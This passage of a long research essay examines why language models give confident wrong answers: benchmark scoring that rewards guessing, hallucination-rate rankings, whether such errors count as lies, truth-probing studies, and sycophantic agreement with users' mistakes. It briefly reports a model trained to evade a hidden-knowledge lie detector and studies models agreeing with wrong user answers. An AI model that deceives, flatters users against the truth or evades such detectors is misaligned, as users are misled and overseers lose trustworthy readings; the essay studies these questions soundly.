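Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model's probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model toward that correction. In this limited sense, the model becomes calibrated, like a weather forecaster who predicts rain about as often as it rains. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that shows good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

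A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often a model will face a question like the one about the birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample of text appear exactly once, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the sample never gave. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least about 20%, subject to some correction terms. For birthdays, these terms lower the guaranteed minimum by roughly 12 percentage points with a million training examples, and by 2 points with 100 million.

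Errors are still not inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never invent a date. But it would predict text poorly, and pretraining selects for models that predict text well. The proof doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time, and Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers do that too.

The theory has little to do with truth itself. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as whatever can occur in the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. In the 2025 version, "error" can mean a plausible falsehood, but that version also assumes that the training text contains no errors. It explains why a model will produce wrong dates, but gives no reason to think that the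 model registers them as guesses.

Not every confident error fits the birthday pattern. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The information was in the question, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Models also repeat misconceptions common in their training text. Someone who repeats a popular myth isn't guessing. LLaMA gave the associated errors about famous people with as much confidence as its correct answers, and these errors are more like repeating a myth than guessing a birthday.

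### What an exam rewards

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than a blank.

The alternative is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the answer is worth on average

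$$q - k(1-q)$$

which is above zero only if $q > k/(1+k)$. Since "I don't know" always scores zero, this is also the point at which answering starts to pay.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

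Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential AI benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contained made-up details. Letting a model search the web doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still scores better than no answer when the search fails. They didn't compare the same model trained under different scoring rules, so they show that developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason to encourage guessing, but not how much of the guessing this incentive explains.

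### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests and ranks AI models, made the same complaint about grading when it launched AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions with a penalty for wrong answers. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

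Leading models differ widely by this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can also change quickly within one company. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

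All these models produce text by predicting tokens, so we can't use that fact to determine which will invent a date and which will decline to give one. That depends on what each model has learned to do when it lacks the answer, which one could call its policy on guessing.

The published figures also show how much the grading matters. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it amounts to a penalty of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. The same arithmetic for the two Gemini models makes it possible to rescore all three under other rules:

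| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | about −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | about 29 |

Each rule has a different winner. The rescoring is a little unfair to Claude, which might have answered fewer questions if it had been told the penalty would be 9.

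Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its overall ranking of models. According to Sebastian Raschka's breakdown, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the total and avoiding wrong answers for 5%. With those weights, one more guess by a model with Carbon's results would raise its total only if the guess had a better than 58% chance of being right. That removes some of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues complained about, at least in this part of one ranking.

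Hallucination rates can differ widely between tests. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, whereas Artificial Analysis measured 51%. A rate depends on the questions and the denominator, so figures from different tests are weak evidence of which model guesses more.

### Scott Alexander's shameless guesses

Scott Alexander thinks models guess in the full, human sense of the word. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he recalls filling in C on multiple-choice tests when he didn't know the answer. But he never wrote "John Smith" when a history test asked who had negotiated a treaty, even though it had a tiny chance of earning a point, and he never invented an essay about Thomas Edison and the cotton gin. People avoid such guesses because they don't want to look ridiculous. Alexander argues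 that a model has no shame, and that over trillions of tokens of training even wild guesses sometimes turn out to be right. It therefore learns to guess all the time, and developers then use post-training to reduce the guessing to a level they find acceptable.

Alexander's account of exams fits the scoring rules well, but his claim that training doesn't punish incorrect guesses is partly wrong about pretraining. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token rather than picking an answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For an unknown birthday, treated as a single choice among 365 dates, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of $\ln 365$, or about 5.9. A model that put 90% on 3 July and spread the rest evenly would have an average loss of about 8.2, because 3 July would nearly always be wrong.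 One reader who replied to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten made the same point about how the loss works.

So pretraining favours giving each possible answer a realistic probability rather than betting on one. A single date appears only when software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If there is a guesser, it more likely comes from post-training, where a grader scores the model's answer.

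### Why he gave up the word "lies"

Alexander first called his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" and writes that he still likes that framing. He thinks a model that makes something up knows what it is doing, like a student who fakes an essay. His friends talked him out of the title by arguing that "John Smith" is the model's real best guess, even though the model knows the guess is very unlikely to be right.

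That is a good reason not to accuse the model of hiding the truth. It doesn't settle whether the model lies, because the traditional definition doesn't require a liar to know the truth. Suppose a witness has no idea who broke into a house. She picks a stranger's name at random and tells the police she saw him do it. She is lying, because she wants them to believe something she thinks is almost certainly false.

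The made-up birthday has some of these features. The user asked for the date only if DeepSeek-V3 knew it, so giving any date implied that it did. If the model had registered that 3 July had about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, it would have been presenting as known a date it took to be almost certainly wrong. Whether that would be a lie depends on whether it also meant the user to believe the date. The fact that right and wrong answers come from the same process is no defence, since a lucky correct date would have involved the same pretence. Answering "possibly 3 July, but I'm guessing" would have avoided the problem without requiring the model to know any more.

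Alexander argues that models know they are making things up because researchers see features related to deception become active during a hallucination. He gives this evidence in one sentence, without describing the models, the features or the test. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so even if the finding is correct, a feature that is active on lies might also be active on fiction, bluffing or anything else that someone has made up. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the wrong paper by Andrej Karpathy, the features that researchers linked to the error tracked familiar names and known answers, not deception.

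A difference in internal activity also needn't amount to awareness. One of Alexander's readers cites two brain-imaging studies, by Cabeza and colleagues in 2001 and by Slotnick and Schacter in 2004, in which true and false memories produced different brain activity although people judged both to be real. A model's internal activity could similarly differ between right and wrong answers without the model being aware of the difference.

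### Do models register their own uncertainty?

To guess as the students did, a model would need some internal sign that it lacks the answer. A spread of probability over tokens isn't enough. Alexander gives the example "I went out with my friend Mr. ____", which many surnames could complete. A model that spreads its probability over them is uncertain how the text continues, but it hasn't failed to learn any fact about the friend. A model might also be sure of a fact and still spread its probability over several ways of wording it.

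The better evidence concerns whether something in a model tracks its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and others at Anthropic as showing that a model's answers to direct questions and its internal activations both carry such information. Cheang and colleagues' 2025 results are more mixed. LLaMA's confidence separated correct answers from errors about unfamiliar people, but not from errors based on a real association with the name. So a model may have a usable signal that it lacks relevant information, but no signal that a strong association is misleading it.

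The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's 2026 experiment stated probabilities that predicted their decisions. But those probabilities were about patients, players and experiments, not the models' own chances of being right.

On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it fully answered. If it had declined questions at random, it would have scored about 93% by answering every question. That is hard to believe, since Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the same ranking, scored only 68%. Carbon must mostly have declined questions it would have got wrong. Something in the model therefore separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, and affects whether it answers.

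The sign could be crude. Carbon might have learned that it usually gets questions about obscure court cases or minor software libraries wrong, as a student might skip every question on the Tudors without considering any of them. In the experiments on familiar names, adding the "unknown" direction to smaller models' activations makes them refuse to answer, which suggests a more specific signal, at least in those models.

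Whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar signal is harder to judge from its score. It might have no good way to recognise the questions it will get wrong, or it might recognise them well and answer anyway because its training rewarded answering. Its wrong answers would resemble Alexander's guesses only in the second case, and a hallucination rate of 59% is compatible with both.

### A policy without a guesser

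A sceptic can accept all these results and still object to the word "guess". One reader on Astral Codex Ten wrote that a model "believes" its hallucinations as much as its correct answers, putting "believes" in scare quotes. This reader sees only pattern-matching and reward-seeking, with no one there to know or doubt anything. On this view, a model asked for a birthday gives a date because training has made a date the likely response.

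Refusals don't refute this. A phone's autocorrect changes an unfamiliar surname into a common word only when its estimate that the change is right passes some threshold, and its developers can raise the threshold so that it changes fewer words. Hardly anyone would say that the phone guesses in the sense the student does. The student understands that the question has an answer she doesn't know, and she could leave it blank, ask a neighbour or admit her ignorance if someone asked.

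The objection is stronger against a model with one fixed habit, such as always supplying a date, than against a model that uses the same estimate in many ways. Kalai and colleagues propose a test that would help to distinguish the two, although they designed it to improve benchmarks. The instructions for each question would state how confident the model must be to answer, such as more than 75%, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. A tester would then vary this threshold and check whether the model's answers and refusals shift as they should. Kalai and colleagues call success at this "behavioural calibration" and leave open whether existing models have it.

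A model that had only learned to give dates would fail, because it would give as many at a threshold of 90% as at 50%. A model that passed would be using a graded estimate of its own reliability to decide whether to answer. This would be another learned policy, but the student also learned when to guess, from years of marked exams, so the sceptic can't disqualify the model because it was trained. The sceptic would have to point to something else the student has, such as a conscious feeling of not knowing, and no pattern of answers and refusals could show whether a model has that.

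Even a model that passed might have no belief about the right answer to conceal when it guessed wrong. For example, it could register that it doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday without having any view about the date.

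## Does a model represent what is true apart from what it says?

A model that wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital knows better only if something inside it favours Canberra, and a sign that it lacks the right answer is not enough. If the repaired version of the same-mechanism argument is right, models never know better in this way, because they have no internal state that both tracks whether a claim is true and affects what they say.

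Researchers have been looking for such a state since 2022, and their results support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that an outsider can decode truth from a model's activations. This could be true even if the model doesn't use that information, just as a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, although the child doesn't use her bones to work out how old she is. A stronger claim is that the model itself uses the information. The strongest is that the state carrying it is a belief.

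### Searching without the answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on human labels. A model that imitates people may repeat their mistakes, and people can't label answers to questions that are too hard for them. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead uses the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

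Take the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The researchers write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for each text. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't succeed just by spotting the last word. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, CCS adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

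$$\underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe to give 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalises a probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible results for the question about Canberra:

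| "Yes" text | "No" text | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last probe assigns zero probability to Canberra being the capital, and it has a perfect score. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so CCS can't distinguish a probe that labels every statement correctly from one that reverses every label. Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, then keeping the better result, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

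Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label over the other. A probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the available information.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model is prompted into giving wrong answers. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would continue the pattern. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, applied to the same model's activations, scored 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them, so the activations seem to have kept the information even as the model's answers got worse. However, the models tested are old, and most of them differ in design from today's chatbots. On GPT-J,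 the model most like today's chatbots, CCS reached only about 62%.

### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, went back to using labels and collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. When they asked one of the models directly whether the statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it was right only about 54% of the time.

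They also give a reason to expect that a system that only predicts text would estimate whether sentences are true. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the text is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that represents which sentence is false will better predict what comes next.

Despite the title, the paper's explanations of why a model would write something that it then marks as false don't involve deceit. For example, a model might write that Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, is in "the republic of", as one might for many African countries. It can no longer finish correctly, because Morocco is a kingdom, so it writes "Niger". In other cases, there may be many ways to phrase the right answer, each less probable than a single wrong one, or a randomly chosen token may lead to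 a wrong answer. The probe reads the activations at the end of the statement, and by then the model may register an error that it didn't register when it chose the words, just as a person can notice a slip after making it without having lied.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) then challenged the method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and at first got similarly good results. Then they added "not" to some of the test statements. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on other topics scored 83% on scientific facts and 41% on negated versions of them. Across six tests of this kind, covering two topics and three layers, five scores were below chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the scores on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

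A score below chance is a clue to what the probe had learned. If it had learned how closely the words in a sentence are associated, it would mark both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, because both contain closely associated words.

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann paired sentences with their negations and found probes that scored very well on the CCS formula but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, such a probe assigned an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent that.

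Better data could fix some of this, but they doubt it could fix everything. To label statements reliably, researchers have to choose settled facts. These are also commonly believed, easy to check online and printed in textbooks, so a probe that detected any of these properties would look like one that detected truth.

They also argue that an accurate probe might not reveal the model's own view. In their example, a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle tells him. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the stocks the uncle buys show that he doesn't believe them. To attribute a view to a model, we'd similarly need to show that the model acts on it.

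### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the weakness of CCS is general. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of $h$ and the "No" text a probability of $1-h$. The consistency term is then

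$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0$$

and the confidence term is also zero, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The probe gets a perfect score for counting letters.

The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could count letters. So Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative, and they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

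In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion from someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes now mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she doesn't like capitalism, but didn't include her answer to the test question. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the answer she would give, although two other unsupervised methods mostly got the topic right. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes in the film experiment may have detected only whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than anyone's opinion.

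*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that CCS tries to remove the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, their wording, and then finds the next most prominent one. That difference may have nothing to do with knowledge.

The word "banana" is easy to keep out of a dataset, but the opinions of a character such as Alice are harder to exclude. To predict text from the web, a model benefits from tracking what different people think, including astrologers and supporters of various political parties. A person's opinions are usually fairly consistent with each other, so adding more rules of logic to the search for what the model represents as true wouldn't separate the model's own view of the facts from that of a character it is simulating.

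In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs plainly contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 answers and used them to test eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. The models may still keep track of the facts while playing a role, but if they do, many current probes don't reliably detect it.

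### Making a false statement count as true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the best early answer to the philosophers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, present it as a case where philosophical criticism directly improved the experiments. Marks and Tegmark built sets of simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They added negated versions of the city and Spanish statements, and paired "larger than" with "smaller than". They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

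Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from probability. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. The more probable negated statements therefore tended to be false, with a correlation between truth and log-probability of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. A probe that had only learned to recognise likely text would do worse than chance on these statements, as did the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text.

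Probes trained on truth did much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. A statement like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" seems to have nothing in common with a bad translation except that both are false.

This still shows only that an outsider can decode the information. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then had it label a new statement about a Spanish word. They then repeated the run, but added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the new statement, scaled to shift the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones. If the model relies on this direction, it should now label false statements TRUE.

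They measured the result with a score. Let $d$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. Then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{false, shifted}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, suppose $d$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the change raises the value for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then 1.3 divided by 1.6, or about 0.81.

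In the largest model, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.81. Subtracting it to make true statements count as false had an effect of 0.95. The statements used to find this direction were not about Spanish words.

The experiment also shows that a probe can read truth accurately along a direction that the model relies on relatively little, so decoding and use need separate tests. Marks and Tegmark's direction was the difference between the averages for true and false statements. Logistic regression, a standard method of training probes, produced directions that classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, steering with the logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for the difference of averages.

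Marks and Tegmark also tested a direction taken from likely and unlikely text. It is a poor guide to truth in general, but when they used it to make the largest model treat false statements as true, it had an effect of 0.68. They suggest this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements they used for the test. That correlation might also explain part of the truth direction's effect. Repeating the intervention on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is negative, would have been a harder test.

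Marks and Tegmark also accept that statements this simple can't separate truth from what people commonly believe. And the model's task was to judge statements supplied by someone else. A state that controls those judgments might have less influence when the model has to come up with its own answer to a user's ordinary question.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question whether a probe should always classify a claim as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, they developed a probe with more than two categories, in part because they think earlier methods rested on faulty assumptions. A model may well have no information about whether a particular claim is true, and a probe with only two categories cannot show this.

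### Facts that hardly ever come out

*Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, used ordinary questions to test more directly whether models hold more facts than they express. It measured a model's knowledge of each answer by the AUROC over pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

The scores can come from the probability the model gives each answer, which determines what it tends to write. They can also come from a probe that reads the model's activations as it processes the question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in more pairs than the probabilities do, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge. Across the three open models they tested, the probe's score was 40% higher on average, which is like ranking 7 pairs out of 10 correctly instead of 5.

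In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, but the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so for practical purposes the model never gives these answers.

It's unclear whether the model knows the right answer when it writes a wrong one. It resembles a person who can't think of an actor's name but picks it out of a list at once. The probe gives a reading only after someone has supplied the right answer for the model to process, so it doesn't show that anything in the model favoured that answer while it was writing a different one. The same doubt applies to the errors that other researchers fixed by supplying the first token of the answer.

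The probe's accuracy may also come partly from its own training. It isn't given the answers to new questions, but it has learned from labelled examples how to weigh the information in the activations, and the model may never weigh it that way. The experiments on factual recall also showed that a probe can do well by detecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject, without detecting whether the answer is true. These results are good evidence that models contain facts they don't express, but much weaker evidence that a model contradicts its own view when it gets one of these facts wrong.

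### When would it be a belief?

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein criticised the early probes and later described what a better one would have to find. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

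Accuracy means that the state should mostly be right about things the model is in a good position to know. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that she has true beliefs about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. The probes of Marks and Tegmark do well on this criterion, but a probe can easily be accurate on settled facts for the wrong reasons. Earlier probes also did well until they were tested on sentences with "not".

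A coherent state gives the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite reading for the negation of either. It should also be consistent across combinations, such as two claims joined by "and". The early probes failed this test badly. Marks and Tegmark got better results by training on statements together with their opposites, though their probes might fail on some other rewording that nobody has tried.

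Uniformity has the weakest support. It requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, so that researchers can read the model's view on questions where they don't know the answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions aligned. In the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were also opposed in the early layers and aligned only in the later ones. Herrmann and Levinstein count such results as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. A model could still track truth with different states for different subjects. They accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though researchers would have no single place to look for them.

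Use requires that the state guide the model's output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for \$50 or a similar one for \$75. Suppose researchers push the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the \$75 player because it is cheaper, it must have been relying on that state to give advice. This is only a thought experiment, but it is a more demanding test than the one with TRUE and FALSE labels, because the model gives its advice without saying whether any statement is true.

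They also explain why use is hard to establish in general. Accurate beliefs make a person better at whatever she is trying to do, which might be informing people or deceiving them. So we can't predict how a change in a model's beliefs would affect its answers unless we know what else influences those answers.

A state that meets these requirements might still lack part of what makes something a belief. Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, although both states represent the same thing. They consider whether advanced AI systems have distinct mechanisms for attitudes like belief and intention an important and little-studied question.

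Smolin and Wilder study belief through a model's decisions. Their experiment, in which one inferred number per case predicted many different answers, also tested whether the decisions were coherent. They put the same decision to a model in three ways. For example, they told it to act if the event was more than 33.3% likely, told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would win two points or lose one. Someone who only wanted the best average result would switch from no to yes at the same degree of belief each time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, came close to this.

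Smolin and Wilder also checked whether one hidden number for each case was enough. Allowing two didn't detectably improve their predictions, as we'd expect if the answers all drew on a single degree of belief. Their tests cover coherence, uniformity across three subjects and, in a loose sense, use. But because the tests measure only behaviour, they can't show that one of the truth directions found by probes is responsible for it.

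That wouldn't matter to some philosophers. On the interpretationist view, which Smolin and Wilder take from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally. No one has to find the beliefs inside the system. An interpretationist would therefore reject the first premise of the repaired argument.

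### What the repaired argument has to deny

A sceptic can accept that truth can be decoded from a model. Murray Shanahan, whose scepticism Levinstein and Herrmann discuss, grants that a language model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But we wouldn't say that an encyclopedia with a misprint knows the correct figure, even if that figure appears on another page.

The sceptic has to deny that the model uses the information. Shanahan argues that a language model only predicts which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann object, for much the same reason as Yetman, that a model's task doesn't determine how the model does it. An investor may care only about profits, but she will still form beliefs about companies, because accurate ones make her money. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict words.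 Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that a model must track the truth, since doing so doesn't help in every situation, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical.

The best evidence that models use a representation of truth is the experiment in which Marks and Tegmark made models label false statements TRUE. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a model both varies with truth and affects its output. A sceptic can still say that the internal state tracks common opinion and only looks like truth because the test statements were so easy. Common misconceptions would test this objection. Farquhar and colleagues ran unsupervised probes on the TruthfulQA questions, and accuracy was poor with an ordinary prompt but improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoided common myths. If the probes had found a stable representation of the facts, these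 instructions shouldn't have mattered.

This gives the sceptic some support, but the experiment tested the probes as much as the model, and Banana and Shed had disrupted these same methods. A failed search is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to evade their own method of reading hidden knowledge. Successful readings also call for caution. Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

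The sceptic might instead concede that models use a truth estimate but deny that it amounts to a belief. They could reasonably question its uniformity, or point to the difference between representing something and believing it. But this concession contradicts the second premise of the repaired argument, which denies that any such state exists, whatever we call it. To keep the conclusion, the sceptic would have to change the first premise so that it requires a full belief. That is easy to defend for lying, since the traditional definition already mentions belief, but harder for knowing better. If a model's answer normally depended on an accurate estimate that favoured Canberra, and a hint from the user made it answer "Sydney" anyway, the sceptic would have to explain what more knowing better requires.

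## When a model agrees with a user's mistake, has it noticed the mistake?

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but agrees with a user who writes "I believe it's Sydney. Am I correct?" The model can produce the right answer, so it isn't simply ignorant. The agreement has three other possible explanations. The model may not notice the error, because it has learned to go along with users and doesn't check what they believe. It may register the error but agree anyway, because something else in the network overrides the signal. Or it may treat the user's belief as evidence for Sydney and change its answer.

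Only in the second case does the model know the user is wrong while it is answering. In the third, it knew this a moment earlier but was too easily persuaded. In the toy formula, an override raises the pressure $p$ and a revision lowers the truth estimate $t$, and either can change the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney".

Social psychologists draw a similar distinction between public compliance, where people agree aloud without changing their minds, and private acceptance, where they come to believe what they hear. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) links public compliance to a wish to be accepted by others and private acceptance to a wish to be accurate. Psychologists can ask a person in private what she really thinks, but a language model's private answer is another output, so researchers have also examined the models' internal workings.

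### A preference that shifts in the late layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The models saw each question once on its own and once after a user's statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. They picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often they gave up a right answer.

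To find out when the preference shifts, Wang and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to each layer in turn. If $l_x$ is the score of option $x$ at some layer, its "decision score" there is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

where $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four scores. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the right answer scores 5, the user's answer 3 and the other two 1, their decision scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

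In Llama 3.1 8B, the first ten layers favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. The right answer then pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19 when the prompt contained no opinion, but the user's answer pulled ahead when it did.

Wang and colleagues report that when the user states an opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the right answer. Their title suggests that the model arrives at the truth and something then overrides it, but the finding fits a revision at least as well as an override. It also fits a model that never recalls the answer because the user has supplied one.

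They then used activation patching to test causes. Copying activations from the plain run into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. However, they did this at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the activations have nearly become the answer. Changing them there would change the model's output under all three explanations.

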